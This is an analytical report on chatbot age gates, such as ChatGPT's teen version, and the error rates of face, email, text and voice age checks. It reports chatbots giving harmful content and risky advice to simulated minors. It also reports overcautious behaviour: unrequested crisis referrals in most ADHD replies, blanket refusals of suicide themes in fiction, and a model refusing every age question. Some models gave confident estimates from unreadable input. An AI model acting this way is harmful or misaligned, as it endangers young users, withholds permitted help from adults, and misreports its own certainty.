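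If the alerts do fail often, a minor in the adult version loses less by going without them. If his parents never linked an account, he loses nothing, because he would not have had alerts in the teen version either. The two versions also hardly differ on homework. ChatGPT for Teens can suggest a tutoring mode to a teenager who asks for a finished assignment, but when the testers left that mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs.

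The testers also posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school coursework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. The test used too few accounts to establish a false accept rate, but it shows that a false accept can last at least a week, and M grows with every conversation in that time. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, so the difference between the versions may be smaller for a child who states her age.

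### Harm to minors in surveys, reviews and lawsuits

Product tests count bad answers, but estimating M also requires knowing how often those answers hurt the teenagers who read them. A survey of nearly 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 offers slightly more direct evidence. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026), 47% reported at least one potentially harmful interaction with a chatbot. That figure combines experiences as different as being asked for uncomfortable personal information (32% of respondents) and being encouraged to take risks or harm themselves (15%). The teenagers described what the chatbot did, not whether it injured them, and HealthDay gives no separate figures for teen and adult versions.

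The results of tests with fictional teenagers depend heavily on the script. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which most chatbots offered crisis resources when a simulated teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026) checked replies from four chatbots against clinical guidelines and found that the replies covered fewer of the relevant points when the simulated teenager had severe symptoms than when the symptoms were moderate. If real conversations follow the same pattern, chatbots give less complete answers to the teenagers whom a mistake could harm most.

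*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared the same models with teen and adult personas. On emotional dependence, the models behaved helpfully in 66.7% of adult cases and 58.9% of teen cases. So if the age gate makes an error, a provider can't count on the model to be more careful with a user who sounds young.

Research on real teenagers mostly finds associations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, reports links between chatbot use and depression, anxiety, eating-disorder risk and suicidality. Most of the studies measured use and symptoms only once, so they cannot show which caused the other. The review suggests that teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are depressed, and that chatbots may also make their depression worse. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes how teenagers' relationships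 with companion chatbots can develop into emotional dependence and replace other relationships, but it does not estimate how many teenagers this happens to.

Chatbots may also help some of them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which conversational agents showed some potential to reduce depression and distress, although the studies were short and paid little attention to safety. If a teen version withholds such help, M could be negative.

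Lawsuits describe the most serious harm. OpenAI faces at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler (2026). *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* is Fowler's account of the same tests from inside Common Sense Media. The lawsuits' claims are allegations until a court has examined them. Even if all were true, they would show that such harm can happen but not how often, because harmless conversations don't lead to lawsuits. To attribute the harm to an age gate, a plaintiff would also have to show that the user was a minor in the adult version and that the teen version would have answered differently.

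M is an average over minors with very different needs. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it. Chatbots may have had nothing to do with this, but a gate that lets 1,000 high-school students into the adult version will probably admit about 200 who have had such thoughts, along with several hundred who mostly want help with homework.

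### What an adult loses in the teen version

Mock and colleagues simulated only teenagers, so their results don't show how much the same instruction would worsen the answers adults get. The best evidence on this is OpenAI's description of the rules. When the company announced its plans for age prediction, it said the version for minors would not discuss suicide or self-harm even in creative writing, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification*. A woman misjudged as a minor while writing a memoir about her brother's suicide would lose ChatGPT's help with the chapters that matter most to her. Someone who uses it for spreadsheets might never notice the change, or might even prefer it, since OpenAI shows no ads in accounts it predicts belong to minors.

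The teen version can also give adults worse information without refusing anything. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. A 40-year-old who asked the same questions in the teen version would probably get many of the same referrals. Each one would do him little harm, though he might start to skip them.

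TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints when OpenAI extended age prediction worldwide in January 2026. Some adult subscribers were put in the teen version and could not discuss more mature topics. Several objected less to the restrictions than to having to verify their age to remove them. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. TechRadar adds that adults may find it insulting to be mistaken for children.

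These complaints show that the error happens and what people dislike about it. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many misclassified adults kept quiet or never noticed. A hundred angry posts could come from two hundred misclassified adults or from two million. Threats to cancel don't measure how many users leave either, since some people who make them stay and other people leave without posting anything.

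### The price of proving one's age

An adult who wants the full version back has to give up some privacy. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. That is more than the yes or no TechRadar described in January. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document.

Lueks and colleagues compile surveys of public attitudes to age checks. Most people support the principle. In 2023, 71% of US adults favoured age verification for social media accounts, and 78% of UK adults wanted it for pornography sites. Fewer people are willing to provide their own data. In a 2025 UK poll by Ipsos, only 37% would prove their age for social media and 19% for dating apps. The gap suggests that willingness depends on how much the person values the service and how embarrassing a data leak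 would be. Neither figure applies directly to a chatbot that someone already uses every day.

Survey results also differ on which method people mind least. In a 2024 Australian study, about 38% of adults were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print, while two-thirds were comfortable showing an official identity card. But in another survey, two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. The countries and the wording differ, so it would be rash to assume that everyone minds a selfie less than showing ID. The Australians were most comfortable with a confirmation token, which proves that someone is an adult without revealing anything else.

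Lueks and colleagues warn that people's survey answers may not match what they do. An adult who told a pollster she would refuse to send a selfie may send one when she has just lost access to a half-finished novel. Someone else may tell the pollster he would send one, then give up when the camera fails.

Being able to prove one's age limits A. A falsely rejected adult who knows about the check and can complete it loses roughly the smaller of two amounts: the loss from staying in the teen version, or the trouble and loss of privacy from leaving it. Suppose two adults would each lose 5 by staying. The first counts sending a selfie as a loss of 2, so she sends it and loses 2 instead of 5. The second counts it as a loss of 8, so he stays in the teen version and still loses 5.

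Many wrongly rejected adults might not verify their age. If a service wrongly rejected 45 adults and they verified at the 37% rate that UK adults gave for social media, about 17 would get the adult version back and 28 would not. A provider that counted only successful appeals would miss more than half of its false rejects.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), submitted on New York's proposed rules for social media feeds, addresses the same problem. EPIC, a US research organisation, recommends that services offer at least two ways to check age, because people differ in which methods they are comfortable with and able to use. It also recommends letting users skip the check and receive the minor's version until they ask for more. OpenAI's design resembles this second proposal. EPIC argues from privacy and free speech and does not quantify either burden.

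### People whom the errors hit harder

Young adults probably bear more than their share of false rejects, because face estimation errs most near the age limit. If age-prediction software misclassifies a 19-year-old student as a minor because of her questions about coursework, Persona's selfie check may misclassify her too. She can still upload an identity document if she has one.

Software that judges age from behaviour could also disadvantage adults with unusual routines or young interests, such as a night-shift nurse or a teacher who plans lessons for thirteen-year-olds. TechRadar suggests that newer accounts, late-night use and questions on teen-relevant topics may all contribute to a wrong prediction. It infers this from the kinds of signals OpenAI says it uses, and did not measure who gets misclassified.

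The evidence on people with disabilities is weaker still. Lueks and colleagues list facial deformities, skin colour and gender among the possible sources of bias in face estimation. These risks are plausible, but the resulting harm has not been measured. For example, someone who cannot hold a phone steady for a live selfie may need another person's help and so lose the privacy of the conversation they wanted to unlock. Ma and colleagues count the publications that raise each kind of concern about age checks, but caution that these counts do not show how often the harm occurs.

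The harm from false accepts is probably just as uneven. The review of generative AI and adolescent mental health suggests that dependence on chatbots may matter most for teenagers with existing psychiatric problems. If so, most of M comes from a small group of minors, and a provider could reduce M by handling crises better in both versions, without changing the threshold.

### Whether the evidence supports a cost ratio

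None of these sources supports a numerical value for M/A. M can be split into four factors: the share of misclassified minors who have a dangerous conversation, how much more often the adult version responds badly in one, the chance that a bad response leads to serious harm, and how bad that harm is compared with one false reject. Surveys give a rough idea of the first factor, and Mock and colleagues estimate something like the second. Nobody has measured the third, on which M/A depends heavily, and the fourth is a value judgement.

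Suppose 10% of misclassified minors have such a conversation, and the adult version answers badly 20 percentage points more often than the teen version. Then 2% of these minors get a bad answer that the teen version would have avoided. Suppose also that serious harm to a minor is 100,000 times as bad as a false reject. The published evidence is compatible with one bad answer in 100 leading to serious harm, and also with one in 10,000. At one in 100, the cost ratio is 20, and a user should get the teen version when the probability that she is a minor exceeds about 5%. At one in 10,000, the ratio is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 83%.

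The evidence better supports differences between kinds of content. The instruction that Mock and colleagues tested made a large difference to emotional dependence and drug advice, so a false accept plausibly does more harm there than with homework, where ChatGPT's teen version gave the finished answers anyway. Among adults, the clearest losses are in fiction and memoir on dark subjects. A company that cites teenage suicide to justify a very high ratio should first show that its teen version responds better to suicidal teenagers, including those who only hint that they are suicidal.

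## Laboratory tests of face and email age checks

A provider has to know how often its gate makes each error, whatever cost ratio it chooses. Testers can measure this for face checks with photos of people whose ages they know. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs software submitted by developers on about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration interviews, border crossings and arrests. Government records supply the true ages. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which NIST updates as new software arrives. The August 2025 edition covers 33 programs.

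The software estimates an age for each photo. The tester then calculates the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the estimated and true ages, ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low. If a 17-year-old gets an estimate of 20 and a 30-year-old gets 29, the errors are 3 years and 1 year, and the mean is 2 years. The tester also chooses a pass mark and counts the minors whose estimates are at or above it (false accepts) and the adults whose estimates are below it (false rejects). Some developers also submitted software that answers yes or no without giving an age, but it did no better than software whose estimates were compared with the pass mark.

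### Why a small mean error can hide many wrong decisions

The best program's mean error fell from 4.3 years to 2.6 on a set of visa photos that NIST has used since 2014. But a provider can't tell from mean error how many minors will pass. Suppose one program estimates 14 for every 17-year-old and another estimates 20. Both have a mean error of 3 years, but with a pass mark of 18, only the second would let the 17-year-olds through.

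NIST's test had a similar result. Programs from Cyberlink and Unissey had the same mean error of 3.7 years on interview photos of girls aged 14 to 17. With a pass mark of 25, Cyberlink's program accepted 2.3% of the girls and Unissey's 12.7%.

The mean error also combines easy cases with hard ones. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) tested a program on 283,515 photos from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Its mean error was 2.94 years. With a pass mark of 18, it accepted 5.67% of minors and rejected 2.35% of adults, but these groups included toddlers and people in their seventies. The researchers note that the rates would be higher among people close to 18. With a pass mark of 60, the age for some pensions, the same program rejected 21.4% of people who were old enough.

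The test treated people's declared birth dates as accurate, but the program is meant to catch false declarations. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be correct estimates of the ages of people who lied.

A rough calculation shows why 17-year-olds are hard to keep out. The better programs in NIST's test have a mean error of about 2.5 years on interview photos of 18- to 24-year-olds. If a program has that mean error and its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, it will put 44% of people aged seventeen and a half at 18 or over. Lowering every estimate by 1.6 years would reduce this to 25%, but the program would then reject 64% of people aged eighteen and a half, up from 44%.

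Rescorla and Cooper report that even the best programs in NIST's test had a more than 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old to be 18 or over, well above the limit New York had proposed for that age. The chart they cite appears to use arrest photos, for which NIST has only the year of birth, so some of the people counted as 17 may already have been 18. That would overstate the error rate, though probably not by enough to make 18 a safe pass mark.

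Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, the test programme whose glossary came up earlier, measured the opposite error. According to Rescorla and Cooper, the trial found these false reject rates for a face check from Yoti, an age-check company:

| True age | Adults rejected |
|---|---|
| 18 | 53% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 21 | 11% |
| 22 and over | 0% |

If a service had equal numbers of users of every age from 18 to 71, these rates would give an overall false reject rate of 2.7%. Yoti could then truthfully say that its check accepts 97% of adults, although it turns away half of the 18- and 19-year-olds. The overall rate would be much higher for a chatbot used by many university students.

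### Who gains and who loses as the pass mark rises

Rescorla and Cooper do not give the pass mark behind the Australian figures, but it was probably close to 18. In NIST's test, Yoti's software rejected far more young adults when the pass mark was 25. The next table compares Yoti's software with Idemia's at pass marks of 25 and 28. The figures come from interview photos and give equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth. The last column also gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

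| Software | Pass mark | 17-year-olds accepted | 18-year-olds rejected | 20-year-olds rejected | All adults rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 25 | 1.9% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 14.0% |
| Idemia | 28 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Yoti | 25 | 6.7% | 91.3% | 75.8% | 9.2% |
| Yoti | 28 | 1.9% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 15.2% |

A challenge age of 25 protects minors well, but it rejects nearly everyone who has just turned 18. Few of these new adults can use the service unless it offers another way to prove their age. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would make little difference to a 45-year-old.

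The same pass mark also produces different error rates with different software. Yoti's program at 28 accepts as many 17-year-olds as Idemia's does at 25, and it rejects a similar share of adults. The weakest program in the test accepted 52% of 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25. A company that announces a pass mark of 25 therefore says little about how many minors get through unless it also names the software and its error rates.

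Whether to raise the pass mark depends on how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. For example, a service might have 100 users aged 17 and 900 adults spread evenly from 18 to 71. With Yoti's software, raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 would keep out about 5 more of the 17-year-olds and reject 54 more adults. That is worthwhile if one false accept is at least 11 times as bad as one false reject. With Idemia's software, the same change would keep out about one more 17-year-old and reject 49 more adults, so a false accept would have to be about 40 times as bad. A higher pass mark helps less with more accurate software because there are fewer false accepts to prevent.

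The benefit of a higher pass mark also depends on the minors' ages. Yoti's software accepted 1.0% of 14-year-olds with a pass mark of 25 and 0.2% with a pass mark of 28. If all 100 minors on the imagined service were 14, raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 would keep out less than one more of them, while the effect on adults would stay the same. The harm to a 14-year-old may be greater, but a pass mark of 25 already keeps out nearly all 14-year-olds.

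NIST also publishes a single figure for how often minors pass, weighted by how likely each age is to try to get past an age check. Hanaoka and colleagues assume for illustration that 60% of 17-year-olds would try, but only about 1% of 13-year-olds. The published figures don't seem to match these weights. For Yoti's software with the age threshold set at 25, the weighted figure is 1.6%, even though 6.7% of 17-year-olds passed and they should make up most of the weight. Until NIST explains the difference, the rates for each year of age are safer to use.

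*Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance*, the study of age checks for virtual-reality headsets, shows that the trade-off gets steeper when age estimates are less accurate. The researchers photographed the hands of 436 people aged 10 to 67 and tested three thresholds on people who were not in the training data. They converted each threshold into a rough challenge age.

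| Approximate challenge age | 16–17-year-olds accepted | 18–19-year-olds rejected | 30–39-year-olds rejected | All adults rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 22% | 50% | 29% | 26% |
| 28 | 6% | 86% | 61% | 52% |
| 30 | 0% | 95% | 77% | 63% |

The researchers recommend the middle threshold, at which 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds pass but only about 48% of adults do. Most people in their thirties fail, whereas a good face check with a similar pass mark would accept most of them. At the strictest threshold no minor passed, but the test group had only seven people aged 16 or 17. Even if the true pass rate were 35%, a group that small would produce no false accepts about one time in twenty. The study shows that hands give some indication of age, but it is too small to show that any threshold keeps out all minors.

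Athar and colleagues tested a program that accepted people with estimated ages of at least 19.8, rejected those below 16.2 and referred everyone in between to a document check. Referring this middle group reduced false accepts from 5.67% to 2.15% and false rejects from 2.35% to 0.78%. These are the people the software is most likely to misjudge, so the value of the improvement depends on how well the document check works for them.

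### Inferring age from an email address

An email check looks for records tied to the address, such as old accounts, that suggest its owner is an adult. The available error rates, which Rescorla and Cooper report, come from a white paper by Verifymy, a company that sells such checks.

| Age | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 11% | 18% |
| 25–29 | 25% | 23% |

In Verifymy's figures, people in their late twenties fail email checks more often than people who have just become adults. Face checks show the reverse, because a face looks less like a minor's with each year past 18. An email check depends on what the records contain, so a 28-year-old who opened a new address last month may fail while a 19-year-old who has used hers for years may pass. Changing the age threshold would do little for the 28-year-old, because she fails for lack of records.

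Rescorla and Cooper give no false accept rate for Verifymy's check, so the figures cover only false rejections. A company also has an interest in publishing tests that make its product look good. Until an independent tester measures both errors on the same people, Verifymy's figures are better evidence that many adults fail the check than that it keeps minors out.

Rescorla and Cooper cite a 2020 US survey in which 15% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no valid government photo ID, compared with 4% of people aged 20 to 24. The adults a face check is most likely to reject, 18-year-olds, are therefore also the most likely to have no ID to show instead.

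### Differences by sex, skin tone and disability

In 30 of the 33 programs that NIST tested, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys to pass a challenge age of 25. Yoti's software accepted 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. A challenge age that looks strict on average may therefore protect boys much better than girls.

Athar and colleagues also found larger errors for women, averaging 3.10 years compared with 2.79 for men. They suggest that makeup and styling may partly explain this. They point out that we can learn little from a gap of 0.3 years about who gets wrong decisions. Their test had photos of only 26 transgender people, too few to report on separately.

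Men may be falsely rejected more often than women. Software from Onfido, a company owned by Entrust, falsely rejected 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women in NIST's May 2026 update, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If software tends to overestimate the ages of women and girls, adult women get through more easily, but girls are less protected.

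NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity instead of measuring skin tone, partly because software may respond to many other features of a face, such as the jaw or cheekbones. For three programs, the table gives the share of 17-year-olds who passed at a challenge age of 25.

| Group | Yoti | Innovatrics | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 11% | 17% | 39% |
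| Girls, East Asia | 12% | 1.4% | 24% |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| Boys, East Africa | 1.2% | 2% | 76% |
| Boys, East Asia | 2.0% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0.6% | 0% | 6% |

Many of these percentages are uncertain by several points, but some of the gaps are far too large to be chance. The gaps also differ between programs. Yoti would protect East African girls better than Neurotechnology would, but a provider can't assume that the program with the best overall score is the best for these girls. A later version of Neurotechnology's software cut the rate for East African boys from 76% to 12% but left the rate for East Asian boys at 37%. Because updates can change the gaps, a provider has to repeat the comparison after each one.

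The hand study did measure skin tone, and its model separated minors from adults about equally well for light, medium and dark skin. This is weak evidence of fairness because the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers estimated skin tone from photos without calibrating the colours.

None of these tests reports error rates for people with disabilities. The hand study excluded people with epilepsy or any condition that affected hand movement. NIST's closest result is that glasses made age estimates worse in most of the programs it examined for this effect. Providers therefore have no figures from these tests for cases such as a 30-year-old man whose medical condition makes his face look unusually young.

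### From test photos to live checks

Dermalog's software had the lowest false accept rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's May 2026 update, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, Biometric Update reports. A provider using the same software could see a higher rate because its users take their own photos. Immigration staff took the interview photos with dedicated cameras and lighting, and people removed their glasses. The border photos came from webcams, often in bad light or with the head turned, and may be closer to a selfie taken at home. Between the interview photos and the border photos, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed a challenge age of 25 rose from 5.6% to 19.7% with Yoti's software, but only from 0.9% to 1.3% with Idemia's.

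Good photos also make inconclusive results look rare. Most of the programs returned an estimate for over 99% of the photos, but officials took most of those photos in person. In a live service, some users also have broken cameras or give up halfway through the check.

NIST's main figures are for one estimate from one photo, but a person at home can often try again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on a one-minute video of a colleague and found that his estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned. Averaging several pictures reduces this kind of error. In the hand study, averaging four pictures cut the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who passed from 6% to zero, without changing the share of adults who passed. But if a service accepts anyone who passes at least once in four attempts, a 6% false accept rate could rise to 22%, assuming the attempts are independent.

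Other errors persist no matter how many photos someone takes. NIST also tested the software on about 2,000 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Six programs overestimated his age in almost every photo, typically by about five years, and NIST does not know why. A 16-year-old whose age was overestimated by the same amount would usually pass a check with a challenge age of 20.

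NIST did not test people who had changed their appearance to look older, which can be expected to raise the false accept rate.

The people who take a live check may also differ from those in the test. ChatGPT's selfie check is mainly for users whom its age prediction software has already classed as minors. These users probably include many 18- and 19-year-olds, some minors who want the adult version, and relatively few 60-year-olds. If Persona's software had the false reject rates that the Australian trial found for Yoti's, and the adults who sent a selfie were evenly spread from 18 to 21, it would reject 37% of them, compared with 2.7% of adults of all ages.

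## Experiments on inferring age from chat text and speech, and the data they need

Researchers testing age inference from conversations have no dataset comparable to NIST's millions of photos with recorded ages, so they have to write the conversations themselves, ask people to donate them, or trust the ages users enter in their profiles. Each choice affects the error rates they find.

### Blogs and social networks

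Researchers were predicting age from text long before chatbots. In 2006, *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, by Schler, Koppel and colleagues, showed that a blogger's age can often be predicted from the blog's vocabulary. Their software distinguished teenagers from people in their thirties more than 96% of the time. But it misclassified many people in their thirties as being in their twenties, and its overall accuracy was about 76%.

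*The Blog Authorship Corpus* covers 19,320 bloggers in three age groups: 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. Because it has nobody between 18 and 22, software tested on it never has to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Error rates measured on this corpus therefore almost certainly understate the errors an age gate at 18 would make.

In *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (2011), Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh trained software to tell posts by 11- to 15-year-olds from posts by older users of Netlog, a Belgian social network. The posts were in Flemish Dutch and averaged about 12 words. The software was right 71.3% of the time when the older group started at 16, 80.8% when it started at 18, and 88.2% when it started at 25. Leaving a gap between the two groups by excluding everyone from 16 to 24 therefore cut the errors by more than half.

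The researchers took users' ages from Netlog profiles and could not check them. They assumed that few were false, but they wanted to catch adults who pose as adolescents, and those adults' profiles give false ages.

### Deciding whether to infer age, and then inferring it

Zhang and colleagues built a system for Chinese conversations that first decides whether to infer an age at all, and only then whether the speaker is under 18. A mention of school or a sad tone is not supposed to trigger an inference, because guessing people's ages without a reason is intrusive. When the system does infer an age, it has to quote the passages it relies on and attach each clue to the right person. If a man writes that his daughter has an exam tomorrow, the exam is better evidence of her age than of his.

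The researchers used 192 requests to test how well the system decides when to start an inference. It started one for 86% of the requests that called for it, and 82% of the inferences it started were justified. If half of the 192 requests called for an inference, as in the full set of 480, the system also started one for nearly a fifth of the requests that did not need it.

A minor gets protection only if the system both starts an age check and judges the age correctly. The system recognised about 90% of minors when it judged their age. If it also failed to start the check for 14% of minors, and the two failures were independent, about 22% of minors would get the adult version instead of 10%. This estimate is rough because the two rates were not measured on the same conversations.

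All 8,328 dialogues for the age judgment are synthetic. The researchers generated 4,338 of them from anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help, after one reviewer had checked each post. They generated the other 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations. They labelled these study dialogues by source, with school topics marked as minor and adult material as adult. This rule doesn't account for adults who ask about school topics, such as a mother asking about her son's algebra homework or a 40-year-old who is finishing school.

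The test was deliberately hard in some ways. The training dialogues stated the speaker's age or stage of life, but the test dialogues only hinted at it. Many of the adults were university students, people studying for professional exams, or young adults with worries much like a teenager's.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with several simpler ones on the 1,665 test dialogues. The table shows their results as the two error rates.

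| System | False accepts (minors missed) | False rejects (adults flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Same language model with a direct prompt | 11.8% | 17.9% |
| Retrained content-safety model with the added structure | 27.3% | 12.4% |
| Retrained content-safety model alone | 47.2% | 6.1% |
| Older Chinese language model, retrained | 36.4% | 30.8% |

Compared with a direct prompt, the full system cut false rejects of adults by about two-thirds but caught only 2 percentage points more of the minors. The content-safety model had almost the same false reject rate as the full system but missed nearly half of the minors.

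The full system compares each dialogue with similar ones from its training data and considers when the person was writing. Without this context, it missed fewer minors (7.7%) but flagged more adults (about 14%). On a service with 100 minors and 900 adults, removing the context would catch about 2 more minors and wrongly restrict about 72 more adults. Removing it would be worthwhile only if a false accept were at least 39 times as bad as a false reject.

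The researchers also gave 40 mostly difficult dialogues to 50 adults in their twenties, who were right 72.6% of the time on average but did little better than chance on a few borderline dialogues. The system scored 60%, 65% and 77.5% in its three runs. The published scores imply that it missed between 8 and 12 of the 22 minors in each run, a false accept rate of 36% to 55%, but flagged only 1 to 4 of the 18 adults. One likely reason is that the system defaults to "not a minor" when the evidence is insufficient.

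Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to real platforms or to other languages. They recommend human review or an appeal when the system is uncertain. They give no error rates by year of age, so a provider can't tell from their test how often the system would mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

### Writers who do not sound their age

A synthetic test contains only the kinds of people its designers thought of. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) instead gave six language models three real answers to a question about happiness on a community-college biology exam and asked them to match the answers with the writers' ages and genders. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, cautious style that happiness means different things to different people and that he was unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old joked about season tickets for ice hockey, and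 a 28-year-old woman wrote the third answer.

| Model | Attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% |

Random guessing would be wrong 67% of the time, so three of the models did worse than chance on this answer. They seem to have treated formal writing as a sign of maturity. The models could use each label only once, so whenever they labeled the boy as an adult, they also had to label one of the adults as the boy. A real gate could make one of these errors without the other.

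The models did much worse when they had to estimate an age without a list of candidates. Lee accepted any estimate within three years of 17, or any range that included 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 33%, while Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never succeeded. An estimate of 20 therefore counted as correct, although it would let the boy through a gate at 18.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The three weakest models reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose confidence rose with its accuracy, and only weakly. The human readers in Zhang and colleagues' test judged their own reliability better. They were right 55% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 79% at the highest.

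Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy across all three answers fell from 94% to 69%, even though this detail had no bearing on who had written which answer. A reminder that writers adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. A provider that rewords its age-inference prompt may therefore have to measure both error rates again.

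Lee's error rates don't apply to teenagers in general, because the test has only three texts and the 17-year-old's answer doesn't fit the stereotype. Lee also didn't test whether people would do better than the models. But the study shows that a teenager can unintentionally fool some models by writing the way he thinks a teacher expects.

Adults can also sound younger than they are. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves directly, for example by giving their age, and asked a language model to assign each user to one of four age brackets. The model scored 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect and placed none of the users aged 45 or over in the correct bracket. It tended to treat contemporary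 interests as a sign of youth.

The experiment suggests that months of conversation may not be enough to prevent errors about age. It did not test an age gate, since the youngest bracket was 18 to 24 and the model could not classify anyone as a minor. A provider could make fewer errors by using the messages that Zaman and Garimella removed, if people told the truth in them.

### Children's voices

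Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) used two existing collections of American children's speech to test language models that accept audio. One has 28 children aged 5 to 10, recorded with a voice assistant in mind. The other supplied classroom recordings of 250 children aged about 8 to 11. The researchers asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were, and repeated each question three times.

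The models placed these children over 13 in between 2.5% and 42.5% of the usable answers, depending on the model and the recordings. The table shows the results for the classroom recordings.

| Model | Over 13, 30-second clips | Over 13, 6-second clips | Over 18, 30-second clips | Over 18, 6-second clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 15.5% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 2.5% | 42.5% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
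| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 5.0% | 29.7% | 0.8% | 16.0% |

The lowest and highest rates come from the same model, and the short clips are cut from the long ones. But the GPT-4o figures for short clips are uncertain, because only 259 of its 750 attempts at the over-13 question produced a usable answer. All three models were more likely to misclassify a child as an adult when given less speech. These errors are worse than the usual mistakes near the age limit, since the children were at least seven years too young for the adult version.

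Gemini's age estimates rose with the children's true ages, so the estimates reflected some information about age in their voices. But on the scripted clips from the younger group, the estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, compared with 1.1 years if it had guessed 7 for every child.

Gemini and GPT-4o did even worse when given only transcripts of the 30-second clips. Each judged the children to be over 13 in 52% of its answers. Some voice products convert speech into text before it reaches the language model, which removes the voice's clues to age. Typed messages may contain other clues, such as a child's spelling, so the transcript result doesn't directly apply to chat.

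During the study, Stewart and colleagues ran into three failures that produced no warning:

- **Corrupted audio.** A piece of software that packaged the recordings for Gemini encoded them twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string. It still gave confident estimates for most of the clips, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. It put one 7-year-old at 48. After a software update, the estimate for the same recording was 7. The researchers had spent months looking for explanations such as background noise.
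- **A replaced model.** OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, partway through the study. Its successor refused both yes-or-no questions on all 924 attempts at each, and never gave an age. The researchers couldn't rule out that the audio had failed to reach it.
- **Contradictory answers.** In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model said that a child was not over 13 but was over 18. Nemotron said that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of one set of clips, but gave a numerical age over 13 for only 8.9% of them.

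A face or text check could fail in the same ways. A provider that tests only the model would miss corrupted input, and a good test result for one model is weak evidence of how well its replacement will work.

Treating unusable answers differently changed the results more than most technical improvements would. On the short clips, GPT-4o's false accept rate for the over-13 question was 42.5% among usable answers. It would be 14.7% if the service treated everyone without a usable answer as a child, and 80.1% if it treated them as over 13.

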